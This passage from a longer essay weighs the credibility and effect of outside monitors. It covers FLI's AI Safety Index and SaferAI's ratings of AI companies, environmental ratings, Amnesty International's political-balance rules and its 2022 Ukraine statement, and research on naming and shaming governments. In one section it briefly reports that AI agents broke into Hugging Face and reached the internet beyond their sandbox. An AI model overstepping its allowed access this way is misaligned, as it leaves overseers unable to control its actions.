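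xAI lost most of its points in Governance and Information Sharing. It had also stopped answering FLI's survey, while Meta had answered for the first time. Answering the survey is itself one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, but if reviewers weighted all ten equally, going from full marks to none on it would cost a company only about 0.07 points overall. xAI lost 0.52. The survey probably matters more as a source of evidence, because a company that doesn't answer gives the reviewers less to credit in other domains. Even so, answering is no guarantee of a better grade. Google DeepMind first answered in Winter 2025, and its Information Sharing grade fell that year from a B to a C.

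xAI's most serious reported misconduct could hardly affect its grade. Reviewers in Summer 2026 criticized the use of its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of people, including minors, but xAI already had an F in Current Harms.

The most puzzling grades are for Safety Frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at certain danger points, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Yet between the two editions Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from a C+ to a B-, and Meta's from a D+ to a C-. The reviewers may have thought that more detailed frameworks outweighed the lost pledges. But a company that wanted a better grade could conclude that describing its risk procedures at greater length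 would help more than keeping a pledge to pause.

Some scores may also have moved because the method changed. DeepSeek's score almost tripled in late 2025 and then fell by more than half, and it would be unusual for one company's practices to improve and worsen that much within a year. In its Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) called its own method "rather Western-centric" and said it might lower the scores of Chinese companies. Reviewers in the next edition gave those companies credit for practices that Chinese law required, and the panel gained a member based in Beijing. By Summer 2026, two reviewers had left and one had joined. The new panel may have given less benefit of the doubt to companies that publish little. This is more likely than harsher grading overall, which would have lowered every score, because the top three companies' scores barely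 moved. On governance, for example, some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

Another limit of grading from documents and surveys is that companies can't report what they don't know. OpenAI had just taken the lead in Risk Assessment, partly for its work with a range of outside testers, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. FLI's evidence on OpenAI included cyber tests by Irregular, the contractor whose error let models from four developers reach the internet. Anthropic had not yet noticed its own models' break-ins, which began well before FLI stopped collecting evidence. This doesn't show that FLI ranked the companies in the wrong order, because the others may have had similar problems.

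### Suspicions of hostility

Like the auditor in the earlier worked example, FLI might be hostile to every developer. It campaigns against the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and its chair, Max Tegmark, said when announcing the Summer 2026 results that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff." Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) warned readers about this history and noted that several reviewers shared FLI's concerns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave dire warnings about AI at a United Nations conference the day before the index appeared. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

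FLI says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest. That addresses the suspicion that a developer has paid them, but readers could still suspect that they all thought poorly of the industry before they started. A panel of outsiders with similar views offers less protection against bias than its size suggests.

The indicators reflect some of FLI's priorities. One is whether a company has endorsed a statement, organized by FLI in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Someone could fairly object to counting agreement with a campaign as a safety practice, but it doesn't seem to have earned anyone a good grade. Z.ai was the only company whose chief executive had signed the statement, and it got a D in Information Sharing and a D- overall. Musk was one of FLI's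 early supporters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and his company received a failing grade. These results make favoritism harder to believe.

The range of scores also counts against the simplest version of the hostility theory. The auditor in the example fails everyone, whereas FLI's reviewers gave Anthropic a B+ in one domain and Mistral an F in most. But a hostile panel could lower every grade by a full letter and still rank the companies in mostly the same order. FLI's bias should therefore make readers doubt its claim that the whole industry is inadequate more than its claim that Anthropic does better than xAI.

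FLI grades Existential Safety as a separate domain with the same weight as the others although, as it acknowledges, the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject. Without that domain, Anthropic's score would rise to about 2.9, a B-, and "no company scored above a C+" would no longer be true, but the top four companies would stay in the same order. FLI has a serious argument for including the domain, since several of these companies say they are trying to build systems more capable than people, but the C+ headline depends on accepting that argument.

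Readers can check much of the work because FLI publishes the definition of each indicator, the evidence reviewers saw on each company, and the survey answers. FLI says the reviewers graded against absolute standards, so one company's good performance does not lower another's grade. However, outsiders cannot reproduce a grade, because reviewers choose their own weights and FLI keeps individual grades confidential. FLI could easily publish those grades without the reviewers' names, which would let readers see whether one or two severe reviewers had pulled the averages down.

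Mistral made a more specific complaint, telling Axios that the index penalizes developers of open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safety controls. The complaint has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from disabling a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once they have the model. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open models, and all of them finished in the bottom five. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the safety framework it had promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

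### SaferAI's ratings

Ratings from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, provide a partial check on FLI's grades. SaferAI published them in July 2025, at the same time as FLI's Summer 2025 index. It examined only companies' published safety frameworks and gave percentages instead of letters. Anthropic received 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI described none of them as better than "weak."

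Both organizations therefore put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and both rated every company poorly. They disagreed about Google DeepMind. SaferAI placed it slightly below Meta, while FLI placed it third, well ahead of Meta and xAI. The two organizations were measuring different things. FLI's reviewers also considered the tests Google DeepMind had run and the information it had shared, and it did much better than Meta on both.

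The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because FLI used SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks as one of its six domains that summer instead of grading the frameworks independently. Removing that domain from FLI's averages leaves the five companies in the same order, so the overlap did not create the agreement about first and second place. But both organizations worry about catastrophic risks and relied heavily on the same company documents, so they might have made the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore better evidence about the order of the top two companies than about how bad the industry is.

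In 2026 FLI still used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but FLI's own panel did the scoring. The panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-, which is closer to SaferAI's view of the two companies than to FLI's overall ranking of them.

### How companies responded

Companies have become more willing to answer the survey, though not steadily. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered in Summer 2025, out of seven companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that winter, making five of eight. FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), announced that five companies had participated "for the first time." It was the first time five had answered in the same round, but three of them had already answered that summer. Five of nine answered in Summer 2026, when Meta joined the respondents and xAI dropped out. Alibaba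 Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral also did not reply. Tegmark told AFP that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times" (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

The companies have mostly ignored their grades in public. When the Winter 2025 edition was published, a Google DeepMind spokesperson promised to keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities," and xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply reading "Legacy media lies." The other six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

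Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may be right, since an employee has to collect the answers and may find that the company has no policy to describe. But he has an interest in saying so, and he gave no example. No company appears to have said publicly that the index led it to change a policy.

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the most plausible example of a change prompted by the index. In Summer 2025 FLI urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their policies, as only OpenAI had. By that winter Anthropic had promised to publish one, and by Summer 2026 it had. But other groups had been asking for the same thing, and California had passed a law protecting employees who report serious AI risks. OpenAI's policy can't be credited to the index, because the company published it only after the press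 revealed its restrictive agreements with departing staff.

Meanwhile, companies have dropped practices that FLI praised. In Summer 2025, its reviewers commended Anthropic as the only company to have run a trial with human participants to measure how much its flagship model would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. A year later, they found that no company had run such a trial for the flagship models they assessed. The three companies with the highest grades were among the four that weakened their pledges to pause.

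### Polluters with poor ratings

The best evidence that poor grades can change a company's conduct comes from environmental ratings. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel studied several hundred American firms rated by KLD, an agency that advised investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. KLD had greatly expanded its coverage for reasons unrelated to any one firm's conduct. This avoided the usual problem with comparing rated and unrated firms, which is that an agency may choose to rate firms that are already changing. They could therefore compare firms before and after their first rating, and compare them with firms that KLD had not rated or had rated more favorably over the same period.

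They measured conduct by the toxic emissions that firms had to report to the US government. Firms with poor initial ratings later improved more than the others. The difference came mainly from firms in highly regulated industries and firms that could reduce their emissions cheaply. A bad rating seems to have had the most effect on firms that had reason to fear regulators or could improve easily.

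What AI companies have done since the first index fits the pattern of making easy improvements. They have published whistleblowing policies and longer safety frameworks, which takes little effort, but have retreated from promising to pause while competitors continue, which could require a major sacrifice. FLI recommends steps that would raise a company's grade "with relatively modest effort."

The regulatory condition is harder to meet. Most of what FLI grades was still voluntary in mid-2026, although new laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois are starting to change that. If Chatterji and Toffel's result also holds for AI developers, the index should have more effect as those laws come into force, because a company with a bad grade will have more reason to expect a regulator's attention.

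FLI also has less financial leverage than KLD had. Investors used KLD's ratings to decide which shares to buy, but there is little sign that investors or customers use FLI's grades to choose an AI company. The worst-rated AI companies have not clearly improved the most either. Meta, which came last in 2024, has doubled its score, but DeepSeek is still failing after three editions and xAI has stopped answering the survey.

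The most important difference is that Chatterji and Toffel could use emissions figures to check whether firms had improved. Those figures came from a source separate from KLD's ratings, and firms were legally required to report them. AI has no equivalent measure, so if Meta's grade rises again next year, the public will have no comparable count of unsafe incidents to check whether Meta has become safer or only better at describing what it does.

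## Amnesty International and the rule of balance

Chatterji and Toffel could check environmental ratings against a separate record of emissions. Human rights monitors seldom have such a record because governments hide their abuses, so facts alone may not dispel a suspicion of bias. During the Cold War, a group that criticized only Communist governments, or only the West and its allies, looked like a tool of the other side. Amnesty International, which campaigns for political prisoners and against torture and executions, tried to avoid that suspicion with written rules about whose prisoners it would help.

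### Three prisoners for every group

In a history of Amnesty's early years, Buchanan dates the organization's formal launch to May 28, 1961, when the British lawyer Peter Benenson published "The Forgotten Prisoners" in the *Observer*. The prisoners in the article included a Romanian philosopher, a Greek communist and a Spanish lawyer. According to EBSCO, Benenson proposed that each group of volunteers adopt three prisoners, one each from the West, the Communist bloc and the developing world. The volunteers would write to the prisoners, comfort their families and pester the governments that held them.

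By the early 1970s Amnesty had more than 1,100 groups, and balance had become formal policy. Amnesty International's *Handbook for Groups* from that period lists three "unwavering rules." Each group had to work at the same time for three prisoners of contrasting political or religious backgrounds. No group could work for prisoners whom its own government had arrested. Amnesty could not adopt anyone who had demonstrably used or advocated violence or engaged in espionage. Amnesty's statute also required an overall balance between its activities in countries of different ideologies.

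The first rule imposed equal blame, while the third was a step toward even-handed reporting. Researchers in London decided who qualified as a "prisoner of conscience" and were supposed to apply the same test everywhere. Amnesty would accept a government's claim that a prisoner had been violent only if a fair and public trial had substantiated it. A committee of three considered doubtful cases.

Suppose that the West held 200 prisoners who met the test, the Communist bloc 2,000 and the non-aligned countries 800, and that 100 groups each adopted one prisoner from each bloc. A prisoner's chance of adoption would be 50% in the West, 5% in the Communist bloc and 12.5% in the non-aligned countries. Judged by adoptions alone, the three blocs would look equally repressive, even if all 300 cases were genuine and every letter about them was accurate. The quota was a reasonable way to share out help,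 but it made the totals useless for comparing governments.

Amnesty also made sure that governments knew about the quota. The handbook told volunteers to stress Amnesty's political balance in their letters and to mention their group's other prisoners, "to show that you are not merely criticising one government." They needed their national section's agreement to hold public events with exiles who opposed the government concerned. The handbook also reminded volunteers seeking prominent supporters that the most effective criticism often came from people known to sympathize with the regime. Chiang and Knight later found a similar pattern in newspaper endorsements.

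Amnesty's funding could also have raised suspicion. According to the handbook, its London headquarters, which did the research, depended entirely on voluntary contributions, mostly from Amnesty's own sections and groups. Amnesty later stated that it took no money from governments or political parties. This gave it a freedom that METR lacks, since no government could punish a harsh report by withdrawing funding. Governments could still keep Amnesty's researchers out of their countries.

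### How governments reacted

Governments objected to Amnesty despite its rule of balance. The Harvard Crimson reported in the 1970s that a Soviet chapter of Amnesty was quashed two weeks after it began. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) recount in *Transnational Information Politics* that conservatives in the United States complained, especially during the Reagan administration, that human rights groups focused unduly on American allies.

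Governments were happier to use Amnesty's findings against their opponents. After Augusto Pinochet overthrew Chile's elected Socialist president in 1973, developing countries cited Amnesty's material against him at the United Nations, as did Communist governments in Eastern Europe. Taipei Times (2001) notes that most developing countries were then highly suspicious of Western criticism of their own records. But they suspected that the United States was behind the coup, which gave them a political reason to use Amnesty's reports anyway. Their use of the reports shows that Amnesty's name carried some authority, but not that they would have believed a report about themselves.

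The public evidence is more favorable but hard to interpret. Amnesty won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1977. In surveys from the early 2000s that Ron and colleagues cite, elite American and Western European respondents trusted it more than other leading nongovernmental organizations. Scholars used its reports as raw data for comparing countries. But Amnesty was also well known, careful with facts and financially independent, and any of these could explain that trust. The surveys also left out audiences in the Communist and non-aligned countries, whom the three-prisoner rule was most obviously meant to reassure.

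Some staff believed that balance mattered to those audiences. Ron and colleagues drew on 68 interviews with staff at Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, the second-largest human rights organization. One Amnesty worker recalled a growing sense, as the Cold War ended, that Amnesty needed more credibility in the global South. This led to more discussion of abuses in the North, though the worker said that real concerns about the death penalty and the treatment of prisoners and migrants also played a part. Another thought Amnesty was credible partly because it could say that it worked on Western Europe equally. But if an organization chooses targets partly to look balanced, how much it criticizes each government will depend on its critics' suspicions as well as on that government's conduct.

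### What predicted Amnesty's output

Ron and colleagues tested what else the volume of Amnesty's reporting reflected. They counted 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases that Amnesty published about particular countries from 1986 to 2000. They compared these counts with estimates of deaths in armed conflict and with state terror scores, which rate torture, arbitrary detention and killings from 1 to 5 (most repressive). The table shows the top five places on each measure, including ties.

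| Rank | Background reports | Press releases | Average terror score | Deaths in armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turkey (394) | United States (136) | North Korea (5.00) | Sudan (1,261,500) |
| 2 | Soviet Union and Russia (374) | Israel and Occupied Territories (128) | Colombia, Iraq (4.87) | Rwanda (1,004,500) |
| 3 | China (357) | Indonesia and East Timor, Turkey (119) | Sri Lanka (4.53) | Afghanistan (760,000) |
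| 4 | United States (349) | China (115) | Afghanistan, Somalia (4.47) | Mozambique (675,000) |
| 5 | Israel and Occupied Territories (323) | Serbia and Montenegro (104) | Myanmar, Sudan (4.40) | Angola (429,000) |

No country in the first two columns appears in the last two. A little overlap appears further down the lists, where Colombia ranks eighth for background reports and Rwanda ninth for press releases.

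The study used a regression covering 148 countries to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The estimates imply that worse abuse did lead to more coverage, with one extra point on the terror scale raising the number of Amnesty's press releases about a country by about 80% and its background reports by about 25%. These terror scores came from Amnesty's own annual reports, so they might have shared its biases, but scores based on the US State Department's reports gave similar results.

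Each background report Amnesty published on a country was associated with about 10% more background reports on that country the next year. Richer countries attracted more press releases, but not significantly more background reports. One more article about a country's human rights abuses in each of *The Economist* and *Newsweek* was associated with about 24% more press releases. A separate analysis of monthly data suggested that Amnesty and journalists influenced each other. The number of nongovernmental organizations based in a country had no detectable effect.

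The results give the Reagan-era complaint some support. Amnesty published more background reports on countries that received more US military aid, even after the study controlled for their level of abuse. Ron and colleagues advise caution because other statistical methods gave different results. Amnesty also had a defensible reason for such a focus, since criticism can do more good where a Western government has influence over the abuser. The Soviet Union and China were near the top of the list, which is hard to reconcile with indifference to Communist abuses.

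### Uneven coverage with one standard

The study's estimates show how far coverage may diverge from conduct. Suppose Amnesty published the same number of press releases last year about two countries. The first is poor and has a terror score of 5. The second has a score of 3, an economy 1,000 times as large, and two more articles a year about its abuses in each magazine. The difference in scores alone would give the poor country about 3.2 times as many press releases. But the rich country's larger economy multiplies its number by about 2.4 and the extra articles multiply it by about 1.5, so Amnesty would publish about 13% more on the less abusive country, even if it checked every allegation in the same way.

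Amnesty's staff gave several reasons for this pattern, some better than others. One manager argued that large countries influence small ones, so their abuses damage international standards more. Another explained that Amnesty raised money by reporting on prominent countries and spent part of it on countries that got less publicity. But one employee complained that Amnesty was "more and more following the media circus," and said its efforts in Afghanistan had declined once Western journalists left.

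Openness exposes countries to criticism, as it does the developers that let METR see the most. An Amnesty activist told The Harvard Crimson that there were probably many prisoners in North Vietnam, North Korea and China, but that Amnesty could not verify this. OpenGlobalRights' *Quantitative data in human rights* describes all records of violations as a "biased undercount," because nobody can observe every abuse. The undercount would mislead less if it were equally large everywhere.

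*The Politics of Naming and Shaming*, an Emory University thesis, finds the same problem beyond Amnesty. Its author used software to analyze nearly 40,000 reports by more than 90 human rights organizations. Organizations that did not work directly with governments had far more information about places with strong civil societies, and tended to report too much on states with good records and too little on states with bad ones. Those that did focused more on the worst abusers but were less likely to criticize them harshly.

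### Whether Amnesty exaggerated

Uneven coverage is compatible with accurate reports, but it may also encourage inaccurate ones. When journalists want comment on a country in the news, a group that stays silent loses attention to other groups, even if it has little reliable information to offer. Hill, Moore and Mukherjee (2013) predicted in *Information Politics Versus Organizational Incentives* that this pressure would make Amnesty more likely to exaggerate. They expected less exaggeration where more domestic human rights groups could supply good information, and where leaders needed the support of a larger share of the people with a say in choosing them, as they usually do in democracies.

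Exaggeration is hard to study because nobody has a true count of abuses to compare with Amnesty's allegations. Hill and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that treated exaggeration as unobserved. It estimated the probability that Amnesty was exaggerating together with the level of abuse it alleged, and allowed for unmeasured influences that might affect both. The results supported all three predictions and suggested that Amnesty rarely exaggerated, which Hill and colleagues attribute to its interest in protecting its credibility.

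This finding is reassuring, but it depends on the model's assumptions and can't replace a back-check of the same prisons. If the model is right, readers should be most careful with Amnesty's statements about countries that are prominent in the news but have few local groups to supply evidence. A three-prisoner quota would have done little to reduce that risk, because it governed how Amnesty distributed its work, not how good its evidence was.

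### Open and closed societies

In October 2009, Human Rights Watch's founder, Robert Bernstein, argued in the *New York Times* that the organization had been created to help people in closed societies and had blurred the line between democracies and dictatorships. He acknowledged that open societies also commit abuses, but said they have a free press, courts and political opponents to correct them. He thought that Human Rights Watch was criticizing Israel far more than the authoritarian governments around it. The organization's leaders replied that democracies can also commit serious abuses, that Israel must meet the same legal standards as everyone else, and that most of their work on the region concerned other governments.

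Bernstein's argument better supports giving closed countries more attention than judging democracies by a looser standard. If newspapers and courts already expose most abuses in one country, another outside report there may add less than a first report on a country where nobody can publish. An organization with limited staff could reasonably favor the closed country. But that doesn't justify excusing an abuse once researchers have found it, and a monitor that routinely spared democracies would look partisan to everyone else.

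Ron and colleagues heard the opposite argument from a Human Rights Watch manager in 2003. The manager thought that American conduct at Guantánamo Bay "lowers the bar for everyone" far more than comparable abuses in China or Egypt, and so deserved more attention. Both are arguments for unequal scrutiny, and both depend on a prediction about where a report will do the most good.

The pattern Bernstein disliked was already present in the 1990s. From 1991 to 2000, Human Rights Watch reported most often on the United States. Sudan, in eighth place, was the only Arab state in the top ten, and Israel and the Palestinian territories came ninth. In a *Foreign Policy* article discussed in Duck of Minerva's *I Am Shocked, Shocked To Learn That Human Rights Reporting is Political* (2009), Ron and Ramos suggested that human rights groups respond to journalists' interest: "Supply rises with demand." That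 explanation doesn't require hostility toward Israel, but it also means the number of reports on a government is poor evidence of how badly it behaves.

### The 2022 statement on Ukraine

Amnesty had a more damaging dispute during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Amnesty International's *Ukraine* (2022), a press release dated August 4, accused Ukrainian forces of endangering civilians and violating the laws of war by operating in populated areas. Between April and July, Amnesty's researchers found evidence of Ukrainian forces firing from residential areas or basing themselves in civilian buildings in 19 towns and villages. They saw soldiers using hospitals as bases in five places, and found soldiers or signs of military activity at 22 of the 29 schools they visited. Amnesty added that none of this justified Russia's indiscriminate attacks, and that it had found no evidence of Ukrainian forces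 in some of the civilian areas where Russia had committed war crimes.

The head of Amnesty's Ukrainian office, Oksana Pokalchuk, resigned the next day in protest. The Atlantic Council's *Amnesty announces review as Ukraine report backlash continues* reports that a co-founder of Amnesty Sweden and as many as 80 members of Amnesty Norway also left. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, accused Amnesty of "manipulative selectivity."

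Russian officials and media, by contrast, quoted the statement extensively on the day it appeared, according to *Amnesty Accuses Ukrainian Forces Of Endangering Civilians, Sparking Angry Response From Kyiv* (Prince, 2022). Quillette's *False Accusations and Ideological Bias* (2022) quotes the Ukrainian journalist Svitlana Morenets, who wrote that Russian media covered only the accusations against Ukraine. Amnesty International USA's *Response to Amnesty International August 4 Press Release* called the Russian authorities' attempts to exploit the findings irresponsible. Amnesty had spent months documenting Russian war crimes, so nobody could easily dismiss its criticism of Ukraine as the work of a Russian ally, and this made the criticism more useful to Russia.

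Critics said that the statement's evidence was weak, that Amnesty had prepared the statement badly, and that it falsely balanced the defender against the attacker. Amnesty commissioned outside reviews, including one by five experts in the laws of war. Their unanimous report, Gillard, Heller and colleagues' *Report of the Legal Review Panel on the Amnesty International Press Release*, supports the complaint about evidence and part of the complaint about false balance.

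Amnesty's evidence that Ukrainian forces had broken the law was weak. The panel accepted that Amnesty's records showed the forces frequently near civilians, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. But soldiers near civilians do not always violate the law. An army must avoid placing military targets in populated areas "to the maximum extent feasible," so an investigator has to know what alternatives the army had. Jordash and Mykytenko argued in *What’s wrong with Amnesty International’s conclusions that “Ukrainian fighting tactics endanger civilians”* that proper research might have shown that Ukraine had taken every feasible precaution.

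Amnesty said there were viable alternatives, such as nearby woods and military bases. It also said it was "not aware" of soldiers asking or helping civilians to evacuate, which is weaker than evidence that they had not done so. Amnesty found a military presence at 22 of 29 schools, but this does not establish 22 violations, because the law does not specifically ban armies from using schools that are not in session. Espreso's *Independent experts find faults in Amnesty International report accusing Ukraine* quotes the panel's judgment that the available evidence did not sufficiently support conclusions about violations of international law. This complaint would be just as serious if the statement had been about Russia.

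The Kyiv Independent's *Head of Amnesty International Ukraine criticizes report published by main office* (2022) reports that Pokalchuk said Amnesty had not involved her team in preparing the statement and had dismissed its objections. Overt Defense's *Amnesty Ukraine* (2022) reports that a spokesperson for her office said its exclusion followed Amnesty's guidelines. Those guidelines had much the same effect as the old rule against working on one's own country. Keeping local staff out of an investigation can prevent bias from national loyalty and sometimes protects the staff from their government, but it also removes people who might notice a mistake.

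Amnesty sent its findings to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence on July 29 and published them six days later without a reply. That was little time for a ministry at war to answer questions about military necessity, which few other bodies could have answered. It is unclear whether a longer wait would have produced a reply. Amnesty International's *Ukraine Organizational Report* (2023) identified a need for better oversight during crises, more consultation with staff and fairer handling of disagreements.

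Some critics thought Amnesty had created a false balance by shifting blame from the aggressor to the victim. In its broadest form, this complaint implies that a monitor should not criticize how a country defends itself. The panel disagreed and concluded that Amnesty could properly examine whether a defender was obeying the laws of war. Those laws bind both sides, and civilians near a school are in danger whoever started the war.

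The panel accepted a narrower version of the criticism. It found that the opening paragraphs could be read as implying that Ukrainian forces were "primarily or equally to blame" for civilian deaths from Russian attacks, though Amnesty had not intended this. Better evidence about the schools and hospitals would not have fixed this problem with the wording. Amnesty International Australia conceded that the statement should have described Russia's violations in more detail.

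Amnesty could point to months of reports on Russia as evidence that its work as a whole was not one-sided, but many readers would have seen only this statement, or a few sentences from it. More context at the top might have reduced honest misunderstanding. It would have had less effect on coverage in Russian media, which left out the criticism of Russia already in the statement. It also might not have satisfied Ukraine's supporters, who, like the students in the Beirut study, might see any division of blame as unfair.

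Amnesty's treatment of the legal review also affects its credibility. It deserves credit for giving outside experts access to internal emails and staff. But the panel's report was dated February 22, 2023, and *The Expert Panel's Review of Amnesty International's Allegations of Ukrainian IHL Violations* (Articles of War, 2023) quotes a late-April *New York Times* report that Amnesty had "sat for months" on the panel's report. An Amnesty spokesperson told The Guardian that staff had reviewed a first draft. Amnesty has since welcomed the reviews' findings, promised to carry out their recommendations, and added links to both reviews at the top of the original statement, which it has not withdrawn.

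## Whether naming and shaming changes governments' conduct

A human rights report can convince people that a government uses torture without making the government stop. Political scientists have used data on most of the world's countries to study whether naming abusive governments makes them behave better. Their findings conflict, partly because the effect is hard to measure.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

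Monitors tend to name the worst abusers most often, though they also focus on prominent countries, as Amnesty did. A simple comparison of named and unnamed governments therefore suffers from selection bias, because the named governments already differed from the rest in ways that affect their later conduct.

Suppose that, without criticism, 20 governments would each kill 500 people a year and 80 would each kill 50. Monitors name 16 of the first group and 8 of the second, and each named government kills 10% fewer people as a result. The named governments then kill an average of 315 people a year and the unnamed ones 74. Naming saved 50 lives a year in each of the 16 more violent countries named, but someone who compared only the averages might conclude that it makes governments four times as deadly.

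Comparing each government with its own past solves only part of the problem, because monitors often speak up when abuse is getting worse. If killings had risen from 100 to 200 and were heading for 400, a report that held them to 350 would still be followed by a 75% increase and could look ineffective. A report can also seem to have reduced killings when it had no effect, because the massacre that prompted it may have ended before it appeared.

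Better reporting also distorts the record. Suppose the police beat 1,000 prisoners in a year and outsiders learn of 20% of the cases. A critical report then draws lawyers and journalists to the country, beatings fall to 800, and outsiders learn of 40%. The recorded total rises from 200 to 320 while the true number falls by a fifth.

Recorded abuse may also fall simply because governments have become better at hiding it. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, notes that leaders typically delegate violations in ways that let them deny responsibility.

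### Terror and political rights after criticism

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first global statistical study of naming and shaming, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She measured criticism in Amnesty's press releases and background reports, in articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and in resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights, then looked at each government's conduct a year later.

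Her two measures of conduct were political terror (killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment), scored from 0 to 8, and abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections, scored from 0 to 6. Her regressions controlled for each country's past repression, wealth, population, wars, treaty commitments and level of democracy. This reduces selection bias but can't remove it, because monitors may react to signs of trouble that these variables don't capture.

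Government terror did not fall after criticism, and it rose slightly after publicity from Amnesty International. Torture and disappearances increased after more of the three sources criticized a government. Political rights tended to improve, but after one year the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The contrast was clearer after five years. Hafner-Burton's estimates imply that by then, a country that all three sources had criticized scored about 0.2 points better on political rights than one that none had criticized, and about 0.6 points worse on terror. The difference in political rights was of borderline statistical significance. After ten years, neither difference was significant.

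Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for why a government might improve in one area and not the other. Some leaders can change election laws more easily than they can control their police, prison guards or armed groups. Others hold an election to satisfy foreign critics and then terrorize voters so that the vote doesn't threaten their power.

She finds both in Nigeria. General Sani Abacha, the country's military ruler in the mid-1990s, held local elections under foreign pressure but used terror to keep people from voting. Olusegun Obasanjo, who won the presidency after Abacha's death, had some real intention to reform. He dismissed senior military officials and opened investigations into past abuses, but he could not stop ethnic and local fighting that killed almost 1,000 people within a few months.

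She expected criticism from all three sources to have the most effect, because a country that only one of them criticizes may have been singled out for that critic's political reasons. Criticism shared by a campaigning group, two magazines and a body of governments should be more believable, yet it did not reduce terror either. Disbelief was probably not the main obstacle, since a ruler who orders torture already knows that the report is true.

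The study can't show that criticism caused the extra terror. As Hafner-Burton acknowledges, governments that used more terror after criticism might have used even more without it.

### Local organizations and outside pressure

In *Shaming and Blaming*, Murdie and Davis (2012) studied when criticism of governments works. They looked at shaming by more than 400 international human rights organizations, a much wider group of critics than Hafner-Burton's. They combined records of this shaming with data on which organizations had a presence in each country and on pressure from outsiders, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*.

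Researchers found that shaming alone was not enough. Governments improved their practices when human rights organizations were also present in the country, or when other states, organizations or individuals added pressure. A local organization can keep collecting evidence and helping victims after foreign journalists leave. Other governments can threaten to withhold something the abuser wants.

An average across all countries can hide such an effect. If criticism reduces abuse by 20% in the quarter of countries with strong local groups and increases it by 5% everywhere else, abuse falls by only about 1% on average. Hafner-Burton's finding of little overall improvement could therefore be right even if criticism works well in some places. She found no sign that democracies or countries that had ratified human rights treaties responded better, but she did not test whether the presence of local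 organizations made a difference.

Later research supports the part about outside pressure. *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions* (Murdie and Peksen, 2013) found that human rights organizations' activities make sanctions against repressive governments more likely. Much of the paper's evidence suggests that the organizations did this by supplying information, not by strengthening local groups. Their credibility matters a great deal here, because foreign officials, unlike the ruler, may have no other way of knowing what happens in the prisons.

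Ordinary citizens may also need the information. In *Makers and Shapers*, Davis, Murdie and Steinmetz (2012) argue that worsening abuse does not by itself make people in repressive countries less likely to believe that their government respects human rights. People who have not suffered abuse may hear little about it unless an outside organization publicizes it.

Researchers disagree about the overall effect. Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) analyzed 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that criticism led governments to repress later challenges less. Hafner-Burton found more terror after criticism in the Americas during much of the same period, though her regional estimate used a reduced sample. Both findings could be true because the studies measured different things. A government might treat protesters more gently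 while its police kept torturing suspects. Snyder (2019) concludes that social science offers "at best tenuous support" for an agenda based on shaming.

### A lottery for reviews

The best way to avoid selection bias would be to choose at random which governments to criticize. The United Nations unintentionally came close to this when it set up the Universal Periodic Review in 2006, in which member states examine one another's human rights records. The review was part of a reform meant to replace a commission that, according to Secretary-General Kofi Annan, governments had joined to protect themselves or to criticize others.

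Each country under review presents a report on itself, and other members then make recommendations in a three-and-a-half-hour session. The country must say which recommendations it accepts. In 2007 the Human Rights Council, which runs the reviews, held a lottery to decide their order.

Schmidt uses this lottery to compare countries in their review years with countries not under review, from 2008 to 2020. Since the draw did not depend on how governments behaved, the two groups should have been equally abusive on average. The lottery did not set every review date. For example, a rule about terms on the Council fixed the review year of 56 countries, but Schmidt argues plausibly that this rule was unrelated to their human rights practices.

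In years when they were reviewed, governments were more likely to grant amnesties to political opponents and to begin prosecuting their own officials for past violations. They were less likely to create truth commissions, which are official inquiries that can uncover new evidence of abuse. Schmidt found no change in how much governments abused people. These results support Hafner-Burton's view that governments respond selectively, but not her evidence that terror sometimes increases. A scheduled review of every country may provoke less anger than a campaign against a single country.

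The lottery can't show what would happen without any reviews. Countries face a review every four or five years, so a government that already intended to free some prisoners may wait until its review to do so. The releases would then look like an effect of monitoring even if the same prisoners would have been freed without it.

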